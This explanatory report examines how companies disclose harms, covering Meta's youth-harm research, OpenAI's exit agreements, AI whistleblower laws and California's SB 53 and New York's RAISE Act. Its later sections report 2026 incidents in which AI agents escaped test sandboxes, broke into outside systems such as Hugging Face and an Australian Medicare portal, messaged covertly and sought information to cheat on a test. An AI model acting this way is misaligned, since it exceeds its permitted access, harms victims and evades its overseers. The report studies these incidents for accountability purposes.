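The districts also accuse Meta of misleading Congress. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes their claim that Meta "never publicly disclosed the results of its deactivation study" and lied about what it knew. The districts say Meta had told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury alone might not have made that answer false, since the reported result concerns Facebook users in general. But the study was relevant to Congress's question, and nobody in Congress knew to ask about it.

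### Surveys that differed from the public figures

Discovery also revealed surveys of what users saw on Instagram. The school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), describes a 2019 survey of 30,000 Instagram users that Meta never disclosed. In it, 18% said they had seen content promoting eating disorders or unhealthy weight loss in the previous week. In a 2021 survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% reported exposure to suicide or self-harm within a week, including 8.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds.

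Meta had meanwhile published an upper estimate of 0.05% for content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, which the districts call misleading. Both numbers can be true because Meta's figure is the estimated share of views that show forbidden content, while the survey figure is based on the number of people who saw at least one example in a week. If each post a user views has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, someone who views 140 posts a week has almost a 7% chance of seeing at least one harmful post. The survey responses also reflected what users thought they had seen, whether or not it broke Meta's rules. A parent would have learned far more from the survey about how likely a child was to come across such material.

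In September 2021, a Meta executive told the Senate that the company used AI to find content promoting eating disorders "and to remove it". In sworn answers that the districts obtained through the lawsuit, Meta later said that its detection software did not delete such content automatically, however high its confidence. The software automatically deleted self-harm content only at a confidence score of 0.94 or more. The districts call the executive's statement a lie, but it may have been only incomplete, since human reviewers may have removed some of what the software found. Without the lawsuit, nobody outside Meta could have checked how the system worked.

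All this comes from one side's brief. Stone said the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and described Meta's safety work as broadly effective.

### Why court files surface years late

In discovery, the districts could ask for all of Meta's research on users' mental health without having heard of Project Mercury. But Meta's lawyers search the files and decide what fits the request. If someone notices that they left something out, a judge can punish them.

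Companies usually hand over sensitive documents under a *protective order*, a court order that limits who may see the documents and what those people may do with them. The opposing lawyers and their experts can read the documents but normally cannot give them to journalists or, depending on the order's wording, to a regulator. A strict order could have stopped Robert Bilott from sending DuPont's blood results to the EPA.

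A document becomes a court record only when someone files it, for example to support a motion. The public then has a presumed right to see it. In California's federal courts, a party that wants to seal a filing about the merits of a case must give "compelling reasons", such as protecting a trade secret. Parties often file a version with passages blacked out and argue later about *unsealing* the rest (opening it to the public). In November 2025 the public could read the districts' quotations about Mercury, but the documents they came from were still secret. Meta had moved to strike those documents. According to Insurance Journal, Stone said that Meta objected to how much the districts wanted to unseal but did not oppose all unsealing.

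Each step takes time. Meta had Mercury's results in 2020, plaintiffs' cases began to reach the combined federal litigation in 2022, and the quotations became public in late 2025. A trial can release much more, because evidence shown in open court is normally public. If the parties settle first, documents not filed in court generally stay under the protective order, and many orders require the side that received them to return or destroy them. A private settlement can also bar the plaintiff from discussing their contents.

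Companies can withhold some documents from their opponents in court under *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Copying in a lawyer is not enough to make a study privileged, but opponents have difficulty showing that a company has misused the privilege when they cannot read the document. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, D.C., rejected some of Meta's privilege claims after finding that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers. She relied on an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

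### The settlement of August 2026

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in Oakland on 18 August 2026. They accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws, and the trial also covered claims by all 29 states that the company had illegally collected children's data (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Eight jurors were to advise the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final ruling.

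No law had required Meta to report its research, so the states argued, in part, that its public statements were deceptive. Before trial, the judge noted that nobody had identified the exact statements at issue and ordered the states to list them. A company that says nothing about an unfavourable study is easier to sue on this basis if it has also told parents its product is safe.

The parties settled in the second week, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. The judge entered the settlement as a court order on 26 August, the day they announced it. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, she raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege.

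Meta will pay more than $12 billion, rising to about $17 billion over ten years if other social media companies settle related claims, CalMatters reported. The judge doubted that the extra payments would come due, because the other companies are not parties to the case, according to the Daily Journal. Some reports give a total of $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. The four states had sought roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so even the full $17 billion would average less than 1% of that per year.

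Most of the settlement's terms concern the product. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and hidden like counts. Only a parent can lift the time limits. Two other terms affect what outsiders can learn. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general, and Meta may not make misleading statements about its safety features. The announced terms do not require Meta to publish internal research, so the public might not learn of another study like Mercury even if the auditor found it.

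Other cases may still make more files public. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. Florida refused to join the settlement. New Mexico had already won its own case, in which a jury set a $375 million penalty in March 2026 and the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million in August, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

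### OpenAI's exit agreements

Haugen and the virtual-reality researchers were willing to speak, but OpenAI had given departing staff a strong financial reason not to, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. Its exit agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

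The secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher who left and said nothing had no concerns or was protecting a large part of their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement. He said he had expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published 2023 company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read the provision. The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never acted on it, because they could not know that it wouldn't.

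Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the terms from its exit papers. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret. That restriction is normal and protects trade secrets, but it can also cover safety test results.

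Two months later, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's other staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC rewards for tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and in October 2024 it published a policy on how staff could raise concerns.

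### What protects AI workers now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to protect staff at frontier developers specifically. In the European Union, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 that let workers report anonymously. The EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 did not cover breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so for the channel's first eight months it did not protect workers from retaliation for reporting a breach of that Act alone. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, but it has not become law.

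| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws, including conduct that defeats a law's purpose | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security flaws that could let someone steal the technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
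| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or the employer |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit, court orders to stop the retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, through the Labor Department or a court |

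SB 53 and the directive both make retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief senior officers and directors every quarter.

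SB 53, the directive and the federal bill would all limit agreements like OpenAI's. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it defines those employees by their current job, so it may not cover former staff. The directive and the federal bill cover people who have left, and neither lets a company make workers sign away their rights. However, most leading developers are American, and the directive would be of little use to a researcher dismissed in San Francisco because it works through the courts and employment laws of EU countries.

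### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former AI workers, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". California's general whistleblower law, for instance, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law, but a dangerous test result may not involve a violation. Haugen could go to the SEC because she alleged that Facebook had misled its investors, but the body-image research did not itself reveal an offence.

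SB 53 partly fills this gap, since its catastrophic-risk provision does not require a breach of law. But it covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

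Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds that long conversations with its chatbot make some depressed teenagers worse. The harm might reach thousands of people, but one at a time, so it would not count as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would protect the researcher only if the company had broken one of the law's other rules, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Meta's research on body image and loneliness would have fallen outside the law for the same reason.

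In Europe, the researcher would have to link the finding to a breach. That may be possible, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to public health. But if the company had studied the problem properly and responded to it, there might be no breach to report, even if the public had never heard of the finding. The proposed federal Act fits best because it would protect the researcher for reporting that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health, even if that failure was legal.

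Whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger can depend as much on the employee's job as on the danger. Suppose an engineer who maintains a developer's computers notices that a model has got around its controls. The danger may be exactly the kind the law describes, but the law would protect a colleague on the safety team who reported it and not the engineer, who isn't responsible for assessing such risks. Unexamined evidence is especially likely to be found by someone in the engineer's position, because the people who come across it are often not the ones assigned to look for it.

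Companies have a reasonable argument for narrow rules. "Danger" is a vaguer standard than illegality, and a broad right to disclose could let an employee who had lost an internal argument hand over trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model. SB 53 and the federal bill reduce that risk by limiting who may receive the information. Neither protects an employee who goes to a newspaper, as Haugen did. The EU directive protects such an employee if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the employee reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

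## The 2026 AI agent incidents: who knew what, and when

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that AI agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' computers. An *agent* is an AI system that works through long tasks by itself using software tools. Developers record what an agent does in a *transcript*, so the company usually has evidence of an intrusion on file from the day it happens, but in several of these cases nobody read it for weeks or months.

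The table also includes three cases in which agents misused or probed outside websites without breaking into them: the German wiki, the SEC and Census Bureau sites, and the US Education Department site. The gaps are largest for Google and Meta, whose incidents the Associated Press described only briefly in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Incident | Date of event | Company noticed | What alerted it | First notice to those affected | Public learned |
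|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | From 10 July | 19 July | Its own security alert | 21 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI: an application on Modal, a cloud platform | 9 July | Not given | Not given | Not given | 28 July, from Reuters |
| OpenAI: a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the news report, according to employees | Not given | Not given | By 7 September, from Reuters |
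| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Its review of past runs | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI: websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau | Not given | Not given | Its review of past runs | Not given | 25 September, from OpenAI |
| Probably OpenAI: US Education Department website | 17 June | Not given | Not given | 25 September, from the research lab Transluce | 25 September |
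| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | August | Gathering files for an outside reviewer | By 9 September | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Not given | Not given | Not given | After early August, following a Wall Street Journal inquiry |
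| Meta: one company | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Early August, from Meta |

Four of the incidents have enough dates to calculate each stage of the delay. Anthropic gave only the month for its older incidents, so those rows show ranges.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to first notice | Event to public disclosure by or about the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 2 days | 11 days |
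| Medicare portal | 55 days | 29 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | 182–242 days | At most 39 days | 221–251 days |

### Unexamined evidence in the companies' logs

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. Staff found worrying transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

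Anthropic and Irregular, the startup that built the tests, had both believed that the tests were sealed off from the internet. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in June for every intrusion it knew about, the company could honestly have said that it knew of none.

The first review also missed an incident. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the search had skipped a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling files for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed an intrusion from January.

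Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet use, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts.

The wider search found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it works. But four cases are a small test, and Anthropic itself decided which other findings were less severe. METR's investigation should provide a better check, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

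OpenAI's review was larger still, covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. By 12 August the review had revealed that an agent OpenAI had asked to research medical spending had intruded into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, although the government said that no personal information was involved. For the first 55 days, OpenAI seems to have left the evidence unexamined rather than withheld it.

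Meta's incident may belong in this group too. It was disclosed about a week after Anthropic's, and ABC News reported that a spokesperson for Irregular said it involved the same problem with the test environment. The timing suggests that Anthropic's discovery led Meta or Irregular to check Meta's tests, but it is also consistent with Meta having already known and stayed silent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could search on Anthropic's scale. A developer that searches less has less to report, so Anthropic's openness about its first search makes its record look worse than that of a company that never checked.

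### Known inside OpenAI but not disclosed

From 12 August the Medicare intrusion was a case of unknown withholding, because OpenAI's security team had documented it and nobody in the Australian government knew to ask. OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face on 26 August, about halfway through the 29 days before it told Australia. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Marles's account does not show whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

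The delay mattered for security as well as diplomacy. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the intrusion. Another intruder could have used the same weakness during those 34 days.

The earlier history of the Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Tests then resumed. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and two days later they began targeting Hugging Face.

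A team had noticed the behaviour, so this was not quite unexamined evidence. According to OpenAI, nobody decided to hide it. The knowledge stayed in one part of the company, as it did at Cruise, where a paralegal drafted a crash report without knowing what colleagues had discussed that morning. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the activity.

The German wiki incident is a stronger candidate for deliberate silence. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over the site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Their accounts, even if accurate, do not establish when OpenAI's management learned of the takeover or whether anyone decided against telling the public.

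### What victims, journalists and researchers found

Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* recounts that the company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alert came three days later, and its staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI says its own monitoring uncovered the agents' activity, but Hugging Face's announcement probably made the connection easier, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified Hugging Face as quickly without it. Hugging Face knew a great deal about the attack but needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents were responsible.

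OpenAI's first announcement did not cover everyone affected. On 28 July Reuters reported that an agent had also reached systems at Modal, which Fortune (2026) confirmed. The same day OpenAI (2026) added to its announcement that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners but did not name them. The shared date does not show whether Reuters' reporting prompted the update or OpenAI was about to publish it anyway. From then on, outsiders knew there were further cases, so they were aware of some of the withholding they had not known about before.

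The wiki story led to more discoveries. On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that six sets of independent investigators had found more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. Reuters noted that this fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that members of an online group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

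The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually could not tell who was running the agents, and much of what they found remains unconfirmed. Unlike a developer, who can match a post to its own transcripts, an outsider has to rely on whatever clues the agent left.

Transluce had better clues in the case of the US Education Department. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used records held by a Portuguese web archive and another public website. It found that agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a department website on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt at hacking. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched a question from a public test of web research. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department said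 it had seen no effect on its services.

Agents sent similar requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Their tactics resembled activity that Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce was more cautious this time and did not confidently blame the company. OpenAI could settle the question by checking its logs, which Transluce has no right to see. Without them, Transluce also could not tell what the agents had been trying to do with some of their requests.

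OpenAI made its own disclosure about US government websites on the day that Transluce contacted the Education Department. Its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two SEC websites and with Census Bureau data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The company said that the agents had reached only public information on the SEC sites and that it had found no sign of a compromise. It said it had discovered the incidents through its continuing review. If so, the evidence went unexamined until that review, but OpenAI could also have known for some time and disclosed the incidents only when outsiders were close to publishing. Neither possibility can be ruled out without knowing when OpenAI first noticed the incidents.

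Google's case is one of those that became public because somebody asked. After the Wall Street Journal inquired, the company confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during tests run by Irregular. According to ABC News, this disclosure came after Meta's, so at least two months had passed since the hacks. It is less clear what Google knew before the inquiry. It might have noticed the hacks in May and said nothing, or it might have learned of them only when Anthropic's announcement prompted it to check its own tests with Irregular.

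In another case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute ran the test, it already had the evidence and did not have to wait for Anthropic to find the incident or decide whether to report it.

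### The companies' reasons for waiting

OpenAI said it delayed telling the Australian agencies about the Medicare incident because it wanted to give them a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, Bot Mutiny reports. It had done that with Hugging Face, publishing what it knew the day after it made the connection, while the investigation continued. In July, however, Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the attacker, whereas the Australian agencies did not know there had been an incident.

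A company may also keep an incident from the public so that it can tell those affected first. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published three days later, withholding most of the transcripts to protect those organisations. This justifies a short delay, since a victim may need to fix a weakness before others learn of it. It cannot explain OpenAI's silence towards the Australian government, which was itself the affected party.

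Disclosing quickly can make the account less accurate. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation, having found that the models leaned towards the conclusion that suited their task despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the earlier analysis.

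Still, the July post had given the victims and the public the central facts, and Anthropic could correct its interpretation later. A developer can report at once that its agent entered a system, then explain why after studying the transcripts. The US order on robotaxi crashes likewise required a quick first report and later updates.

### Australia's complaint

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made the Medicare breach public on 24 September after speaking to Altman. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI had given notice by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

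OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, so it should have contacted someone senior directly instead of using that address, which is better suited to a stranger reporting a software fault. The email said what the agent had been able to read and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, ABC News reported.

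The government caused part of that wait. Information Age's timeline shows that nobody at Services Australia saw the email for nearly 36 hours, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Messages between government staff also show that they worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

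The 98 days between the intrusion and Albanese's announcement therefore divide into three periods:

- For 55 days, the intrusion was in OpenAI's records but apparently nobody had noticed it.
- For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not.
- For the last 14 days, the government had OpenAI's email but the public knew nothing.

(It was already 19 June in Canberra when the agent got in, so a strict count would make the first period a day shorter.)

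OpenAI apologised and said it would set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. The public learned much of the detailed timeline only in November, when Gallagher released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

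In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. The Next Web reports that the company has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Whether California's or New York's law already required a report depends on how each defines a reportable incident. A duty to notify victims, including those abroad, within three days of discovery would have required OpenAI to tell Australia 26 days earlier. It would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery unless it also required OpenAI to check its agents' transcripts sooner.

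## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: what developers must report

California's SB 53 relies on frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The reporting requirement had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way but has shorter deadlines.

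### Who has to report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by improving an older model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

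Large developers must publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each company set its own standards. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

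The second is a transparency report, due by the release of each new frontier model. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, capabilities and risks at release. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report that covers details such as intended uses and supported languages and need not mention catastrophic risk.

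A developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something has been withheld, and a regulator knows that a full version exists.

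Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries or incident reports. From January 2027, the office must report each year to the legislature and governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

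New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring its text close to SB 53. The act uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53. Kwon and Casper describe the two laws' provisions on internal use as nearly identical. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
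| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration with the state | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewed every two years |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
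| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In California only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and its size depends on how serious the violation was. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

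### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

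California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet this definition, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is largely because of the statute's wording.

Under the first heading, a developer must report a theft of weights only once somebody has been hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model, the developer could wait to report it until the copy had contributed to an injury, when it would be far too late to contain the copy. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, nobody was physically hurt, so this heading did not apply.

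The catastrophic-risk category has the same high threshold as SB 53's whistleblower rules: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving one of a few listed kinds of behaviour. The list includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, so the hack fits it well. But nothing reported about the damage suggests losses near $1 billion. The more natural reading is that a risk of 50 deaths has materialised when the deaths occur, though one could argue that "harm resulting from" such a risk includes a small harm that might have become a catastrophe.

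SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment, which most people would call a loss of control, would not be reportable as one without a death or injury.

Deception is the one heading that does not require harm, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI should have reported. The agents had exchanged messages and used the internet without permission. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on a test of their hacking skills. That test was presumably not designed to see whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for such tests may not apply. But breaking through a weak point in a network is not necessarily deceptive, and SB 53 does not specify how large an increase in catastrophic risk counts as "materially" more. A lawyer could argue either side, and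 the company makes the first decision about whether to report, as DuPont did with PFOA.

This definition fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for the law. In its findings, the legislature describes incident reporting as a way to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An escape that injures nobody is a good example of an emerging risk, but three of the definition's four categories exclude it.

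Even with a lower threshold, California's 15-day reporting deadline for the 2026 incidents would have started only when the developer discovered each incident, and the report would have gone to the state instead of the victim. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention victims or foreign governments.

### How the law became so narrow

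Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the hack, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, Pho reported. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Wiener has a good case that this would have covered the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

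The veto is only part of the explanation, because legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes they had made to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, which probably explains the references to death and injury. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and made assessments of internal models confidential. Business groups including the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

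The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the hack, makes the best argument for a narrow definition. It says that companies interpret a vague definition differently, so regulators cannot compare their reports, and that a broad definition buries serious cases among trivial ones. The Forum would require companies to report only events that meet concrete thresholds, and would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It argues that companies would share less if telling others about a near miss created a legal duty to report it. It also warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause.

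The concern about volume is reasonable but does not justify a threshold as high as California's. Anthropic's search of its records flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found only four serious intrusions. Reporting every flagged transcript would have overwhelmed the state, but a duty to report each time a model enters another organisation's computers without permission would have produced four reports from that search. Such a rule would be specific and still much broader than SB 53. The concern about deadlines is weaker, since SB 53 requires only a short, plain statement of what happened and lets developers amend it later.

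California might not have learned anything through voluntary channels either. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. So far the Forum has tried this only among member companies, and it says it is still exploring sharing with governments.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, a member of the Forum, called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity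 throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

Mandatory monitoring would help uncover unexamined evidence, which a wider definition of "incident" would not. But monitoring had already detected the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI had no duty to report it. OpenAI made the request nine days after it recorded the intrusion and 20 days before it told the Australian government.

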